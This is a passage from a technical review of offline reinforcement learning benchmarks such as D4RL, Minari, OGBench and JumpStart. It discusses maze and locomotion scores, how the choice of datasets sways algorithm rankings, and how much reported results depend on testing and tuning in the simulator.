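| umaze | 65.0 | 97.7 | 74.0 | 46.3 | 100.0 |
| umaze-diverse | 55.0 | 95.3 | 84.0 | 79.0 | 96.7 |
| medium-play | 0.0 | 36.7 | 61.2 | 33.0 | 70.0 |
| medium-diverse | 0.0 | 16.3 | 53.7 | 5.7 | 56.7 |
| large-play | 0.0 | 20.0 | 15.8 | 20.7 | 86.7 |
| large-diverse | 0.0 | 16.0 | 14.9 | 6.7 | 26.7 |

In 2020, CQL beat behaviour cloning on all six AntMaze datasets. On the rebuilt data, behaviour cloning beats CQL on five of them, and the two are nearly tied on the sixth, large-play. The two versions therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether pessimistic value learning is better than imitation.

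The evaluation procedure accounts for some of the difference. As with Minari's locomotion scores, the new figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, here averaged over three runs. If a policy succeeds 20 per cent of the time, its score over 100 episodes has a standard error of 4 points, so the best of twenty such scores would average about 27. Choosing the best checkpoint can't explain a rise from zero, because a policy that never reaches the goal scores 0 every time, and it can't explain why CQL's scores fell.

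The remaining possible causes are the simulator, the maze software, the algorithms' code and the inputs. Minari's version of the ball task is goal-conditioned. If the rebuilt ant also receives its goal as an input, behaviour cloning on Minari is goal-conditioned too, and its scores of 16 to 37 on the medium and large mazes would be unsurprising. CQL may have scored lower because its settings suited the old data. Nobody has separated these causes, so an AntMaze score reflects both the algorithm and the particular build of the maze.

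Even within Minari, small differences in the data have a large effect on scores. AWAC reaches the goal in 86.7 per cent of episodes on large-play but only 26.7 per cent on large-diverse. The two datasets use the same maze and robot but differ in where the recorded journeys start and end. Each score averages only three runs, so one unusual run could move it by as much as 33 points, which is still well short of the 60-point gap.

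The ball's scores are even harder to compare over time. In 2020, SAC trained offline without protection against extrapolation error scored 88.2 on umaze, the best result there. On large it scored −1.9, and the best method reached only 40.6. Minari's replacement, PointMaze, uses different reference returns as well as goal inputs, and Younis and colleagues warn against comparing it with published Maze2D results. On PointMaze's large maze, AWAC scores 111.8, CQL 63.3 and behaviour cloning 42.3.

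### OGBench

OGBench, which Park and colleagues released in 2024, is the main successor to these mazes. It tests offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which one policy has to reach any goal it is given. It keeps D4RL's medium and large layouts and adds giant, which is twice the size of large, and teleport, which is the same size as large but contains black holes that move the robot to a random exit.

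The agent's body is a point, an ant or a humanoid with 21 joints. The hardest D4RL ant task takes about 400 steps, while the longest humanoid route takes about 3,000. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) lists a state of 29 numbers for the ant and 69 for the humanoid. Some tasks replace these numbers with small camera images.

Each maze has up to three kinds of dataset:

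- *Navigate* contains long journeys between random goals by a competent but noisy policy.
- *Stitch* contains only short journeys of at most four maze cells, so a policy may have to join up to eight of them to reach a test goal.
- *Explore* contains aimless wandering, in which the script picks a new random direction every ten steps and adds a lot of noise to the actions.

A policy's score is its success rate over five fixed pairs of start and goal, with small random changes to each.

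The navigate and stitch datasets use the same body, maze and tests, so comparing them isolates the effect of shortening the journeys. In the large ant maze, HIQL's score fell from 91 on navigate to 67 on stitch. Contrastive reinforcement learning (CRL), which estimates the value of the recorded behaviour from whole trajectories, fell from 83 to 11. In the giant maze, HIQL fell from 65 to 2. These datasets therefore seem to measure stitching, which D4RL's mazes mostly do not.

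### Which mazes are still hard

A distant goal also makes it hard to learn which direction to move. Suppose a policy loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. The value of a state 400 steps from the goal is about −98, and moving one step closer changes it by 0.018. At 3,000 steps, the change is less than a trillionth of a point. No neural network is that accurate, so its errors determine which direction looks better.

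*Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this. Option-aware temporal abstraction (OTA), a 2025 method, treats a fixed number of recorded steps as one. If ten steps count as one, the 3,000-step route has 300, and moving one of these longer steps closer to the goal changes the value by about 0.05. However, the value function can no longer tell apart places within ten steps of each other. The paper's own method, GITA, trains one value function for many step lengths and guides the policy with whichever length gives the clearest signal.

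In *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wibault, Gorceix and colleagues (2026) work on the subgoals instead. Their method, QSO, learns a compact code for instructions such as "two metres down", so that experience from one corridor helps in another. The table compares the best result from the six methods Park and colleagues tested with the best result from the methods newly tested in these two October 2026 papers.

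| OGBench task | Best in 2024 | Best newer result |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, giant, navigate | 65 | 78 (GITA) |
| Ant, giant, stitch | 2 | 72 (DSHARSA) |
| Ant, large, explore | 10 | 72 (GITA) |
| Ant, teleport, stitch | 39 | 69 (OPAL) |
| Humanoid, giant, navigate | 12 | 91 (OTA) |
| Humanoid, giant, stitch | 3 | 90 (QSO) |
| Ant from images, giant, navigate | 47 | 21 (GITA) |
| Ant from images, giant, stitch | 0 | 7 (GITA) |

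Wibault and colleagues also ran two other hierarchical methods, DSHARSA and OPAL, for comparison. Most of the state-based mazes have gone from nearly impossible to mostly solved in two years, although some of the apparent progress comes from differences in implementation. For example, HIQL scored 2 in the giant ant maze with stitch data when Park and colleagues ran it, and 54 when Wibault and colleagues did.

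Mazes seen through a camera remain hard. In the giant image-based ant maze, GITA scores far below the 47 that CRL scored in 2024, and no method in the original tests scored above 1 per cent with an image-based humanoid. Outside the mazes, the best score on the hardest manipulation task, rearranging four cubes, is 4 in the comparison by Wibault and colleagues.

Many methods without a hierarchy also still fail in the long humanoid mazes. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares thirteen methods in the large humanoid maze, and on one of the five goals none succeeds more than 9 per cent of the time. OGBench also has single-goal versions with an ordinary reward, which are closer to D4RL's format. On these, *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its own method succeeds 3.5, 76.2, 0.0, 41.2 and 19.5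 per cent of the time on the five goals of the giant ant maze. The maze, robot and recorded movements are the same for all five goals, so a score for one goal, which is all that D4RL measures, may reveal little about performance on the others.

### What reaching the goal shows about safety

A maze score measures how often the ant reaches the goal in time. An ant that scrapes along every wall gets the same point as one that walks cleanly down the middle of the corridor. Near misses don't affect the score, and a fall lowers it only if it stops the ant from arriving in time. HIQL's score of 87 on D4RL's large mazes means that about one episode in eight fails, and those failures count the same whether the ant stopped or kept ramming a wall.

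The policy is also tested in the same maze where the planner recorded the data. The ant's 29 numbers describe its position, posture and movement, but not the walls, so a policy trained on them in effect learns the layout of that maze. If someone blocked a corridor after training, the policy could not detect the obstacle and would probably walk the ant into it. The goals vary, but each lies in an area the data cover. Fu and colleagues ensured this by checking that the recorded ants had passed through each corridor several times.

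The mazes give more encouraging evidence about learning from non-expert data. GITA's score of 72 on the explore data shows that a learner can learn purposeful navigation from aimless, very noisy movement. But the noise in those recordings is random and the coverage is wide, and none of the maze datasets come from a collector that keeps making the same wrong turn.

OGBench's teleport maze comes closest to testing caution. Entering a black hole sends the agent to one of three exits at random, and one of them is a dead end. Suppose the safe route is worth 60, and the exits are worth 90, 60 and 0. The black hole is then worth 50 on average, so a sensible policy takes the safe route. Some methods, however, overvalue the black hole because they learn each state's value by giving extra weight to the better outcomes in the data, much as IQL gives extra weight to the better actions. If underestimates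 count nine times as much as overestimates, the black hole's estimated value is 79, and the policy enters it.

Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL) learns distances between states and assumes that actions have predictable results. With the point robot and navigate data, it scored 86 in the large maze, which is predictable, and 4 in the teleport maze, which involves chance. These were the best and worst scores among the six methods. HIQL fell from 58 to 18, while plain goal-conditioned cloning fell only from 29 to 25. Park and colleagues attribute the larger falls to optimism about chance events. The only penalty for a bad gamble was a failed episode.

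## What comparisons of algorithms on these benchmarks show

Papers on offline reinforcement learning usually present a table of normalised scores for each algorithm on each dataset. On the locomotion tasks, the best scores have risen a great deal since 2020, and several datasets now leave little room for improvement. The ranking of the algorithms, however, changes with the choice of datasets.

### The first results, in 2020

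When Fu and colleagues released D4RL, they ran the offline algorithms of the time on it, mostly with default settings. On data from trained agents, the methods could match the behaviour policy if it was an expert and beat it if it was mediocre. Fu and colleagues expected this because earlier papers had tested the methods on similar data. The gains could be modest, as on halfcheetah-medium, where BC scored 36.1 and the best method scored 46.3.

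The methods had more trouble with medium-expert data. Most made little use of its many expert steps, which a learner could have copied if it could tell good behaviour from mediocre behaviour. One version of BRAC, which penalises the policy for departing from the recorded behaviour, scored 46.3 on halfcheetah-medium and 41.9 on halfcheetah-medium-expert. On the corresponding Walker2d datasets, it scored 81.1 and 81.6.

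Apart from the Hopper results described earlier, there were a few exceptions. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which considers only actions similar to the recorded ones, rose from 40.7 to 64.7 on HalfCheetah. CQL reached 111.0 on Walker2d.

### How much room is left

In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) rewrote ten established algorithms in a common style and trained each five times on each of the fifteen D4RL locomotion datasets. The ten are not the current record holders, so their best scores are a lower bound on what is now possible. On medium-expert data, the best scores are 104.5 for HalfCheetah, 109.9 for Hopper and 114.8 for Walker2d, so at least the best methods no longer show the failure seen in 2020.

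The table lists the other results with the dataset statistics given earlier. Three of the winning algorithms have not yet been described. SAC-N is SAC with many value networks, and it uses the lowest of their estimates. EDAC also trains those networks to differ from one another. MOPO learns a model of how the robot moves and trains the policy partly on experience simulated by that model.

| Dataset | Average score in the data | Best recorded episode | BC | Best of the ten algorithms |
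|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper medium | 44 | 100 | 55.7 | 101.8 (ReBRAC) |
| Hopper medium-replay | 15 | 99 | 25.0 | 103.0 (CQL) |
| HalfCheetah medium | 41 | 45 | 42.5 | 72.8 (MOPO) |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 27 | 42 | 37.3 | 69.0 (MOPO) |
| Walker2d medium | 62 | 92 | 63.8 | 87.9 (CQL and SAC-N) |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 15 | 90 | 23.8 | 86.9 (EDAC) |

On Hopper and Walker2d, the best algorithm's average comes within five points of the best episode in the data. These methods now achieve routinely what was rare in the data, and the small gap suggests that there isn't much more to extract. On HalfCheetah, however, MOPO's policy trained on the medium data scores about 8.8 points per step, compared with 4.8 for the recorded agent. It runs far faster than anything in the recordings, so it must spend much of its time in states that the data do not cover. A cautious policy would avoid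 those states, but HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so the score rises with the extra speed and doesn't reflect most of the risk.

The random datasets appear to leave the most room for improvement, with best scores of 34.1 on HalfCheetah, 31.4 on Hopper and 20.7 on Walker2d. MOPO's score on Hopper is almost exactly the score for standing still, and it was the same to within a tenth of a point in all five training runs, so MOPO almost certainly learned to stand still. SAC-N's 20.7 on Walker2d is also close to the score for standing still, which is 22. HalfCheetah is the only one of the three on which an algorithm clearly learned to travel from random data.

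Scores above 100 are also possible, since Minari's HalfCheetah and Walker2d experts outperform D4RL's reference agents. Nobody knows how close a learner trained on D4RL's medium data could get to the Minari experts' performance.

No algorithm scores best on every dataset. Over the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets, EDAC averages 88.6, ReBRAC 88.0 and BC 52.1. But papers often leave out the expert datasets, where EDAC scores 2.3 on HalfCheetah and 4.9 on Hopper. BC scores 93.0 and 109.5 on these, and ReBRAC does about as well or better. A reader who saw only the usual nine datasets would rank EDAC first and not learn that it can fail completely on narrow data like the expert datasets.

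Algorithms have more room to improve when data are scarce. Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AdamO*, trained six algorithms on 10,000 steps from each of the same nine kinds of dataset, which is only ten episodes for HalfCheetah. The best average was 72.6. ReBRAC with its usual optimiser averaged 63.8, some 24 points below its average on the full data. Zhang and colleagues had found that a tenth of halfcheetah-medium was nearly as good as all of it, so the lack of data seems to matter only somewhere below a tenth.

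### Six methods with nearly the same score

Scores differ even less between methods on Minari's locomotion datasets. Younis and colleagues trained BC, TD3+BC, AWAC, CQL, IQL and BC-10%, which clones only the 10% of episodes with the highest returns. On Hopper, average scores across the three skill tiers range from 94.5 for CQL to 96.1 for AWAC, with BC at 95.4. Each underlying score comes from three training runs and ten test episodes per evaluation, so a 1.6-point difference is very weak evidence that one method is better than another.

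No method beats BC by more than 3.5 points on any of the nine Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d datasets. The methods differ mostly because some of them fail. On the Walker2d expert data, five methods score between 100.3 and 102.3, while AWAC scores 29.4. On the HalfCheetah expert data, BC scores 105.6, CQL 65.2 and TD3+BC 50.0. These datasets can reveal when an algorithm is worse than imitation, but they are poorly suited to showing that one is better.

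One likely reason is that Minari has no equivalent of D4RL's medium-replay data, where a method that can pick out the good episodes scores much higher than BC. Younis and colleagues call their scores "sanity checks and a starting point, not a leaderboard".

### JumpStart's 162,864 policies

A bigger experiment is the obvious way to study small differences between algorithms. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. Of the datasets, 29 come from Minari's rebuilt D4RL tasks, 28 come from its MuJoCo collection, and 57 are new recordings of Atari games. The analysis excludes five Atari datasets that contain almost no reward.

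Five of the ten algorithms are BC, CQL, IQL, ReBRAC and Decision Transformer, and a sixth is BCQ. The other four are forms of imitation:

- BCP is BC trained only on episodes above a chosen percentile of return.
- ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) predicts a short sequence of actions at a time, which reduces the build-up of small errors.
- VQ-BeT sorts actions into discrete codes, so that it can represent several distinct ways of doing a task without averaging them.
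- Diffusion Policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a sequence of actions.

Only BC, BCP, BCQ, CQL and Decision Transformer ran on the Atari games.

Omi and colleagues tried about 200 combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a researcher fixes before training, for nearly every pair of algorithm and dataset. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and scored each algorithm on a dataset by averaging over the best quarter of its combinations.

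The scale differs from both D4RL's and Minari's. A random policy still scores 0, but a score of 1 corresponds to the dataset's average return, so a policy that scores above 1 gets a higher return than the behaviour it learned from.

A plain average over datasets can mislead on this scale. In one MuJoCo task, the agent must balance a pole on a cart, and the medium agent drops the pole after about 100 steps. BCQ, IQL and ReBRAC learn to keep it up and score 11.13, while BC scores 1.59. In a plain average over the 28 MuJoCo datasets, this dataset alone would put BC a third of a point behind those three algorithms.

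Omi and colleagues therefore report the *interquartile mean*, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They also report the *optimality gap*, the average shortfall below 1:

$$\text{optimality gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(1 - x_i,\, 0)$$

Here $x_i$ is the score on dataset $i$, and a lower gap is better. Suppose an algorithm scores 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 11.1 on four datasets. The plain average is 3.4, the interquartile mean is 0.95, and the optimality gap is (0.5 + 0.1)/4 = 0.15. The interquartile mean describes typical performance. The optimality gap is more useful to someone worried about failures, because a very high score on one dataset can't offset a failure on another.

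*Kendall's tau* measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of algorithm pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that appear in opposite orders. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Ten algorithms form 45 pairs, so if two rankings agree on 36 and disagree on 9, tau is 0.6.

Omi and colleagues checked their scoring rule by retraining one strong configuration for each pair of algorithm and dataset with five new random seeds, then ranking the algorithms again. On continuous control, meaning everything except Atari, the new and old rankings agreed closely. Tau was 0.94 when algorithms were ranked by interquartile mean and 0.83 when they were ranked by optimality gap.

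**The leaderboard.** ACT comes first overall on continuous control by both measures, but different algorithms lead on different groups of tasks.

| Group (number of datasets) | Highest interquartile mean | BC |
|---|---|---|
| Ant mazes (6) | 0.88 (ACT) | 0.22 |
| Ball mazes (8) | 0.28 (BCQ) | 0.19 |
| Robot hand (12) | 0.75 (Decision Transformer) | 0.57 |
| Kitchen robot (3) | 2.13 (ACT) | 1.74 |
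| MuJoCo (28) | above 1.03 (IQL) | 1.02 |
| Atari (52) | 0.99 (BCP) | 0.95 |

The MuJoCo group, which includes the walking robots, is nearly saturated here too. Seven of the ten algorithms have interquartile means between 1.017 and 1.035, so they typically earn a few per cent more than the recorded agent. Their optimality gaps vary more, from 0.010 for ACT to 0.088 for BCP, so again they differ mainly in how often and how badly they fall short of that agent's score.

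After tuning, behavior cloning (BC) ranks near the middle in continuous control, though earlier studies often ranked it at the bottom. The two overall winners, ACT and BCP, do not estimate values. ACT ignores rewards, and BCP uses them only to choose which episodes to copy.

Tuned BC looks strong in JumpStart partly because most of the locomotion data there come from agents worth imitating. JumpStart's MuJoCo datasets come from Minari, so they too lack the random and medium-replay data on which imitation does worst. The results therefore don't show that imitation has caught up with offline reinforcement learning in general.

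CQL's results are the most confusing. In JumpStart it comes last on continuous control and third of five on Atari. Omi and colleagues suspected their own code, but when they ran CQL's original implementation on their datasets, it did about as well. Yet on Minari's Walker2d expert data, CQL scores 0.37 in JumpStart and 100.3 out of 100 in tests by Younis and colleagues. Both papers set the top of their scales at the expert's average return.

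The two teams used different software libraries. Younis and colleagues also scored the best checkpoint of each run, while Omi and colleagues scored the last, and CQL's performance can collapse late in training. JumpStart's scoring rule may lower CQL's score further, since an algorithm that works with only a tenth of the hyperparameter combinations will have many failures in its best quarter. Whether that is unfair depends on how much tuning a user can do.

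### Choosing the datasets can choose the winner

JumpStart includes enough datasets to show how a smaller study would have ranked the algorithms. Omi and colleagues drew 2,000 random subsets of the 57 continuous-control datasets at each of four sizes. They ranked the algorithms on every subset and counted how often an algorithm other than the overall winner came first by both interquartile mean and optimality gap.

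| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

With 25 datasets, the rate falls to about 10%. This includes only cases where both measures give the same new winner, so a paper that reported only one of them would get a different winner at least as often.

These subsets were random, but a researcher who wanted a particular result could search for a subset that produces it. Among the 8,000 subsets, Omi and colleagues found a 12-dataset subset that puts ACT clearly first, a 10-dataset subset that favours Decision Transformer and a 12-dataset subset that favours BCQ. The effect is similar when a team, without meaning to cheat, stops adding datasets once its method looks good or leaves out a task on which the method's code kept crashing.

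The usual D4RL locomotion comparison has nine datasets, fewer than any subset in this experiment. All nine come from the same three robots, so they are less varied than a random sample of nine would be. If an algorithm wins on them, that is good evidence that it is better on those robots, but only weak evidence that it is better on other tasks.

Even a very large leaderboard is a poor guide to a new task. Omi and colleagues left out all the datasets for one environment, ranked the algorithms on the rest, and compared that ranking with the actual ranking on the omitted datasets. Kendall's tau averaged 0.32, so the leaderboard ranked about two-thirds of algorithm pairs in the right order, compared with half by chance. Its top three included the best algorithm on 47.4% of the datasets.

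A statistical model that also used facts about each dataset, such as its size, episode length and source, raised this to 63.2%. The best of the model's three suggestions scored only 0.03 points below the best algorithm. The model is therefore useful for someone who has a new dataset and enough budget to test all three suggestions.

### Model-based methods outside locomotion

The model-based algorithms MOPO, MOReL and COMBO are the clearest case of methods that did well on the walking robots and badly elsewhere. Each trains several neural networks to predict the next state and reward from the current state and action. The policy then learns partly from simulated steps generated by these networks, so it can try actions missing from the data.

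Imagined steps are useful only if the networks predict them correctly, and differences between the networks' predictions suggest that they may be wrong. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward when the predictions differ, and MOReL ends the imagined episode when they differ too much. COMBO lowers the value of unfamiliar actions, much as CQL does.

Jackson and colleagues compared all ten of their algorithms on nine D4RL datasets, six of which were not locomotion datasets. Three of the six involve a robot hand turning a pen, and the others are a kitchen task, a ball maze and an ant maze. On these six datasets, none of the three model-based methods ranked above sixth or beat BC, however much tuning the comparison allowed. The papers that introduced these methods tested them only on locomotion.

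Designers may simply have tuned the model-based methods to running robots. The locomotion tasks also gave these methods an unusual advantage, because model-based methods have generally copied the rule for ending an episode straight from the simulator. The rule gives the exact height and tilt at which a hopper in the model's predictions counts as fallen, so the methods don't have to learn this from the data. Jackson and colleagues kept this shortcut to make their results comparable, but they consider it unrealistic and advise against it. There is no exact formula for the states in which a real machine fails, and learning to recognize those states is one of the most important parts of safety.

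MOPO, MOReL and COMBO also do worse than BC on hopper-medium, scoring 46.6, 27.0 and 3.1 against BC's 55.7. Part of the problem seems to be how these methods train the policy, since Jackson and colleagues got better results by keeping MOPO's model and replacing the rest with ReBRAC. The hybrid beat the three older methods on six of the nine datasets and roughly tied with MOPO on the other three.

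### What a difference in scores means

Large differences in these tables are reliable for the dataset and simulator tested. On hopper-medium-replay, CQL scores 103.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3 over five training runs, and BC scores 25.0 with a standard deviation of 5.3, so CQL earns far more reward.

It is harder to establish why one algorithm outscores another, because algorithms differ in many ways at once. In their experiments with 10,000 steps, Qiao and colleagues changed only the value networks' optimiser, the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. Their version keeps the weight matrices close to orthogonal, which helps to stop errors in the value estimates from compounding. TD3+BC's locomotion average rose from 29.6 to 66.1, and its rank among the six algorithms rose from last to third when all six used the new optimiser. Someone comparing only the published versions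 would have attributed TD3+BC's low score to its central idea, when the standard optimiser was largely responsible.

A policy can outperform its training data without learning from the rewards. On Minari's simple hopper data, BC, which ignores the rewards, scores 1.94 in JumpStart, almost twice the return of the agent it imitates. IQL, which uses the rewards, also scores 1.94. The imitated agent falls about halfway through an episode on average, so a copy that stayed up throughout would earn about twice as much. Imitation may prevent many of the falls by smoothing out the random variation in the recorded actions.

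An average can also hide a policy that fails outright. EDAC averages 75.1 on walker2d-medium, but the standard deviation over its five training runs is 40.9. Four policies that score about 93 and one that scores about 2 would give these figures. A user who trained EDAC once on these data might get a policy that walks very well or one that falls almost immediately, and could not tell which without running it.

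The model-based results show that a method's success on one task may not carry over to another. None of the comparisons changed a robot after training, so they give no direct evidence about how a high-scoring policy would perform if its environment changed.

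## How much testing in the simulator the reported scores depend on

An offline algorithm learns without acting in the environment, but someone still has to choose its settings, such as how strongly TD3+BC should imitate the recorded actions. Researchers usually train many policies with different settings, run each one in the simulator, and report the best score. With a simulated hopper, this takes only computing time. On a real robot or in a hospital, every run would try an unproven policy on the machine or on patients, which is the risk that offline learning is meant to avoid. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a safety concern, because existing methods can't reliably estimate from the data alone how a policy will perform when first used.

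### D4RL's separate tuning tasks

In 2020, Fu and colleagues warned that extensive tuning in the simulator leads to over-optimistic expectations. They proposed that researchers tune their settings on some tasks and then measure final performance on others, without further tuning. Among the walking robots, they assigned HalfCheetah and Walker2d to tuning, and Hopper and Ant to evaluation. Each tuning maze had a separate evaluation version.

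Later papers mostly abandoned the split between tuning and evaluation robots. The usual nine locomotion datasets mix tuning robots with an evaluation robot, Hopper, and leave out Ant. According to Jackson and colleagues, many papers tune on the same datasets they report scores for, and often don't state how many test runs the tuning took. Some also use different settings, or different ranges of settings, for each task, which they argue amounts to proposing a new method for every task.

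Copying scores from other papers puts results with different tuning budgets in the same comparison. *Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (2026), for example, takes its baseline scores from the best results in the baselines' own papers and runs new experiments only where a score is missing. The teams that produced those scores may have tried very different numbers of settings, such as five for one baseline and fifty for another.

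### The online evaluation budget

*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) was the first paper to systematically measure how much reported scores depend on testing in the simulator. It defines the *online evaluation budget* as the number of trained policies a user may try in the real environment before choosing one. The budget depends on the problem, and in the strictest case the user may try only one policy.

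Their main example uses NeoRL's published results for seven algorithms, each trained on Hopper data with between 3 and 30 settings. Suppose a user picks $B$ of an algorithm's policies at random, measures the return of each, and keeps the best. The *expected online performance* is the average return of the policy kept, $E[\max(V_1, \ldots, V_B)]$, where the $V$s are the returns of the chosen policies.

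Behaviour cloning had only three policies, and its figures are consistent with returns of about 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179. A user who tests one policy can expect the average, 1,794. Testing two and keeping the better one gives 2,057 on average, because the better policy earns 2,179 in two of the three possible pairs and 1,813 in the other. Testing all three gives 2,179.

The table shows four of the seven algorithms. PLAS restricts the policy to a learned range of actions that resemble the recorded ones.

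| Algorithm | 1 policy | 2 policies | 3 policies | 8 policies | 15 policies | Best of all (settings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | 2,179 (3) |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,391 | 2,603 | 2,832 (30) |
| PLAS | 1,475 | 1,833 | 1,996 | 2,316 | 2,507 | 2,507 (15) |
| MOPO | 11 | 18 | 24 | 46 | 63 | 78 (30) |

A conventional paper would report only the last column, where CQL beats BC by 30 per cent. BC is the better choice for a user who can try up to four policies, since CQL still averages only 2,161 with four. The difference is about 1 per cent when the user can try only one, so these results are stronger evidence that CQL's advantage depends on testing than that BC is superior.

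The MOPO row shows that the tests themselves could be risky on a real robot. A hopper earns about 125 points by standing still for one second, and none of MOPO's 30 policies earned more than 78. Testing them all on a real robot would probably have made it fall 30 times in quick succession without finding a usable policy.

The comparison is uneven because CQL had ten times as many settings as BC, so Kurenkov and Kolesnikov trained BC, CQL and TD3+BC with equal numbers of settings on simulated energy management, stock trading and industrial control. BC was again competitive when only a few policies could be tested in the simulator. The NeoRL results for other robots also changed with the number of policies tested. On Walker2d, for example, CQL led PLAS only up to nine or ten policies.

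The measure assumes that trying a policy reveals its true return, but in practice estimating that return takes many episodes. It also reflects only the best policy found and leaves out what happens while the user tests the others. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov acknowledge that this limits its use in risk-sensitive fields such as driving and healthcare.

### The Clean Slate protocol

Jackson and colleagues count individual test episodes instead of policies. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, they first separate four settings that papers often treat as one:

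- **Zero-shot:** the user trains one policy and deploys it without any testing or later changes.
- **Selection before deployment:** the user trains several policies, tests them for a limited number of episodes, and deploys the best.
- **Selection after deployment:** the user trains several policies, deploys one, and may switch to another depending on the results.
- **Offline-to-online:** the user deploys one policy and continues to train it on the new experience.

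Most researchers in the field describe a goal close to zero-shot deployment, meaning that a policy is deployed without first being tested in the environment. Jackson and colleagues find that the policies in many papers were in fact selected before deployment, using an unlimited and unreported number of tests in the simulator.

Their protocol makes the number of simulator tests explicit. It defines a method as an algorithm together with a range for each setting that stays the same for every dataset. For SAC-N, the range is 5 to 200 value networks. For ReBRAC, the weight on imitation in the policy's objective ranges from 0.0005 to 1. A wide range may yield a better policy, but finding it takes more tests, and the method's score reflects this.

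The evaluation then runs as follows:

1. The researchers draw settings at random from the range and train 20 policies on a dataset.
2. They run each policy for many episodes and store every return.
3. They draw 8 of the 20 policies and simulate a user who has to choose among them. A program called a *bandit* picks one policy at a time and sees the return of a single stored episode.
4. After each episode, they note which policy the bandit currently rates highest and record that policy's true average return.
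5. They repeat the simulated choice 500 times and average the results.

The bandit rates each policy by its average return so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as it tests the policy more. It therefore uses most of its episodes to test policies that look good or that it has hardly tried. It sees one episode at a time, which matters because a single hopper run may end in a lucky success or an unlucky fall, and a user with a real machine would see the same noise.

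The result is a curve of score against number of test episodes. Papers usually report roughly the score with unlimited testing. ReBRAC had the highest score at one or more points on the curve for five of nine datasets from several D4RL domains, and IQL did for four.

Whole curves also support stronger claims than single scores. Jackson and colleagues combined ReBRAC with IQL's way of weighting good actions and called the result TD3-AWR. It scored higher than ReBRAC at every testing budget on six of the nine datasets. On those six, a user can choose TD3-AWR over ReBRAC without knowing how many tests they will be able to run.

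### Why more testing can make the choice worse

Some of the curves dip at the start because the bandit chooses worse policies after a few more tests. Jackson and colleagues traced this to what they call *distractor policies*. Among the ReBRAC policies trained on hopper-medium, they found a cluster that had a lower average return than the best policies but higher returns in its best episodes.

Suppose, for example, that there are eight candidates. Four are steady and score 100 in every episode. The other four are distractors, which score 105 in half their episodes and 50 in the rest, for an average of 77.5.

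- After testing one randomly chosen candidate once, the user can only keep it. It is equally likely to be steady or a distractor, so its true average is about 89 in expectation.
- After testing all eight once, the user picks a distractor if any of the four happened to score 105. This occurs 15 times out of 16, and the expected true average drops to about 79.
- With repeated tests, the bad episodes pull the distractors' averages down, and the user settles on a steady policy that scores 100.

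Adding candidates makes the problem worse, because each new distractor could have a lucky episode. Jackson and colleagues found that the dip deepened as the number of candidates grew, and they advise limiting that number based on how many tests are available.

The effect matters for safety because testing is most limited where failures do the most harm. A careful team with a real robot might allow each candidate policy a single trial. If it keeps the policy with the best trial, it will tend to choose an erratic policy over a reliable one. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's analysis can't show this tendency because it treats each policy's return as known after one deployment.

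### How many settings a search needs

Omi and colleagues used JumpStart's training runs to compare the variation between policies trained with different settings with the variation between policies trained with the same settings but different random seeds. The settings caused more variation than the seeds in 92 per cent of the 731 pairs of algorithm and dataset, or 83 per cent with outlying settings removed.

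The error bars in most papers come from repeated seeds, so they leave out the variation between hyperparameter settings, which is usually larger. Extra seeds can't make up for trying too few settings. Among the best quarter of settings, however, the two kinds of variation are about equal, so seeds matter more once a search has found good settings.

On continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 of about 200 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A team can therefore find a good policy well before it knows which algorithm is better. On the Atari games, the ranking mostly settled within 10 to 25 trials, while the best scores kept rising.

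Testing each policy for 100 episodes, as JumpStart does, takes 2,500 to 5,000 episodes for 25 to 50 trials of one algorithm on one dataset, and 20,000 episodes for 200 trials. D4RL's halfcheetah-medium dataset contains only 1,000 episodes, so the 200-trial search would run twenty times as many episodes in the environment as the algorithm has to learn from. A real hopper that stayed upright would have to run continuously for 44 hours to complete 20,000 eight-second episodes. A user could test each policy for fewer episodes, but would get noisier scores and be more exposed to distractors.

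Omi and colleagues wanted to compare algorithms after thorough tuning, so they didn't limit testing. They also argue that for very large modern models, the number of candidates one can train may be a tighter limit than the number one can test. That is plausible where a good simulator exists or a failed trial is harmless, but it doesn't help a user whose first failed trial could injure someone.

Settings can also come from other tasks, much as D4RL's original split intended. For six algorithms, Omi and colleagues pooled the best tenth of trials from each environment in a group and took the median value of each setting. They applied these values to environments outside the group without first testing any settings there. The interquartile mean score was 0.47 with a software library's default settings, 0.70 with the borrowed settings, and 0.93 after full tuning on the target environment. Borrowed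 settings thus gave about half the benefit of full tuning, less than a user would expect from published, fully tuned scores.

### The best checkpoint or the last

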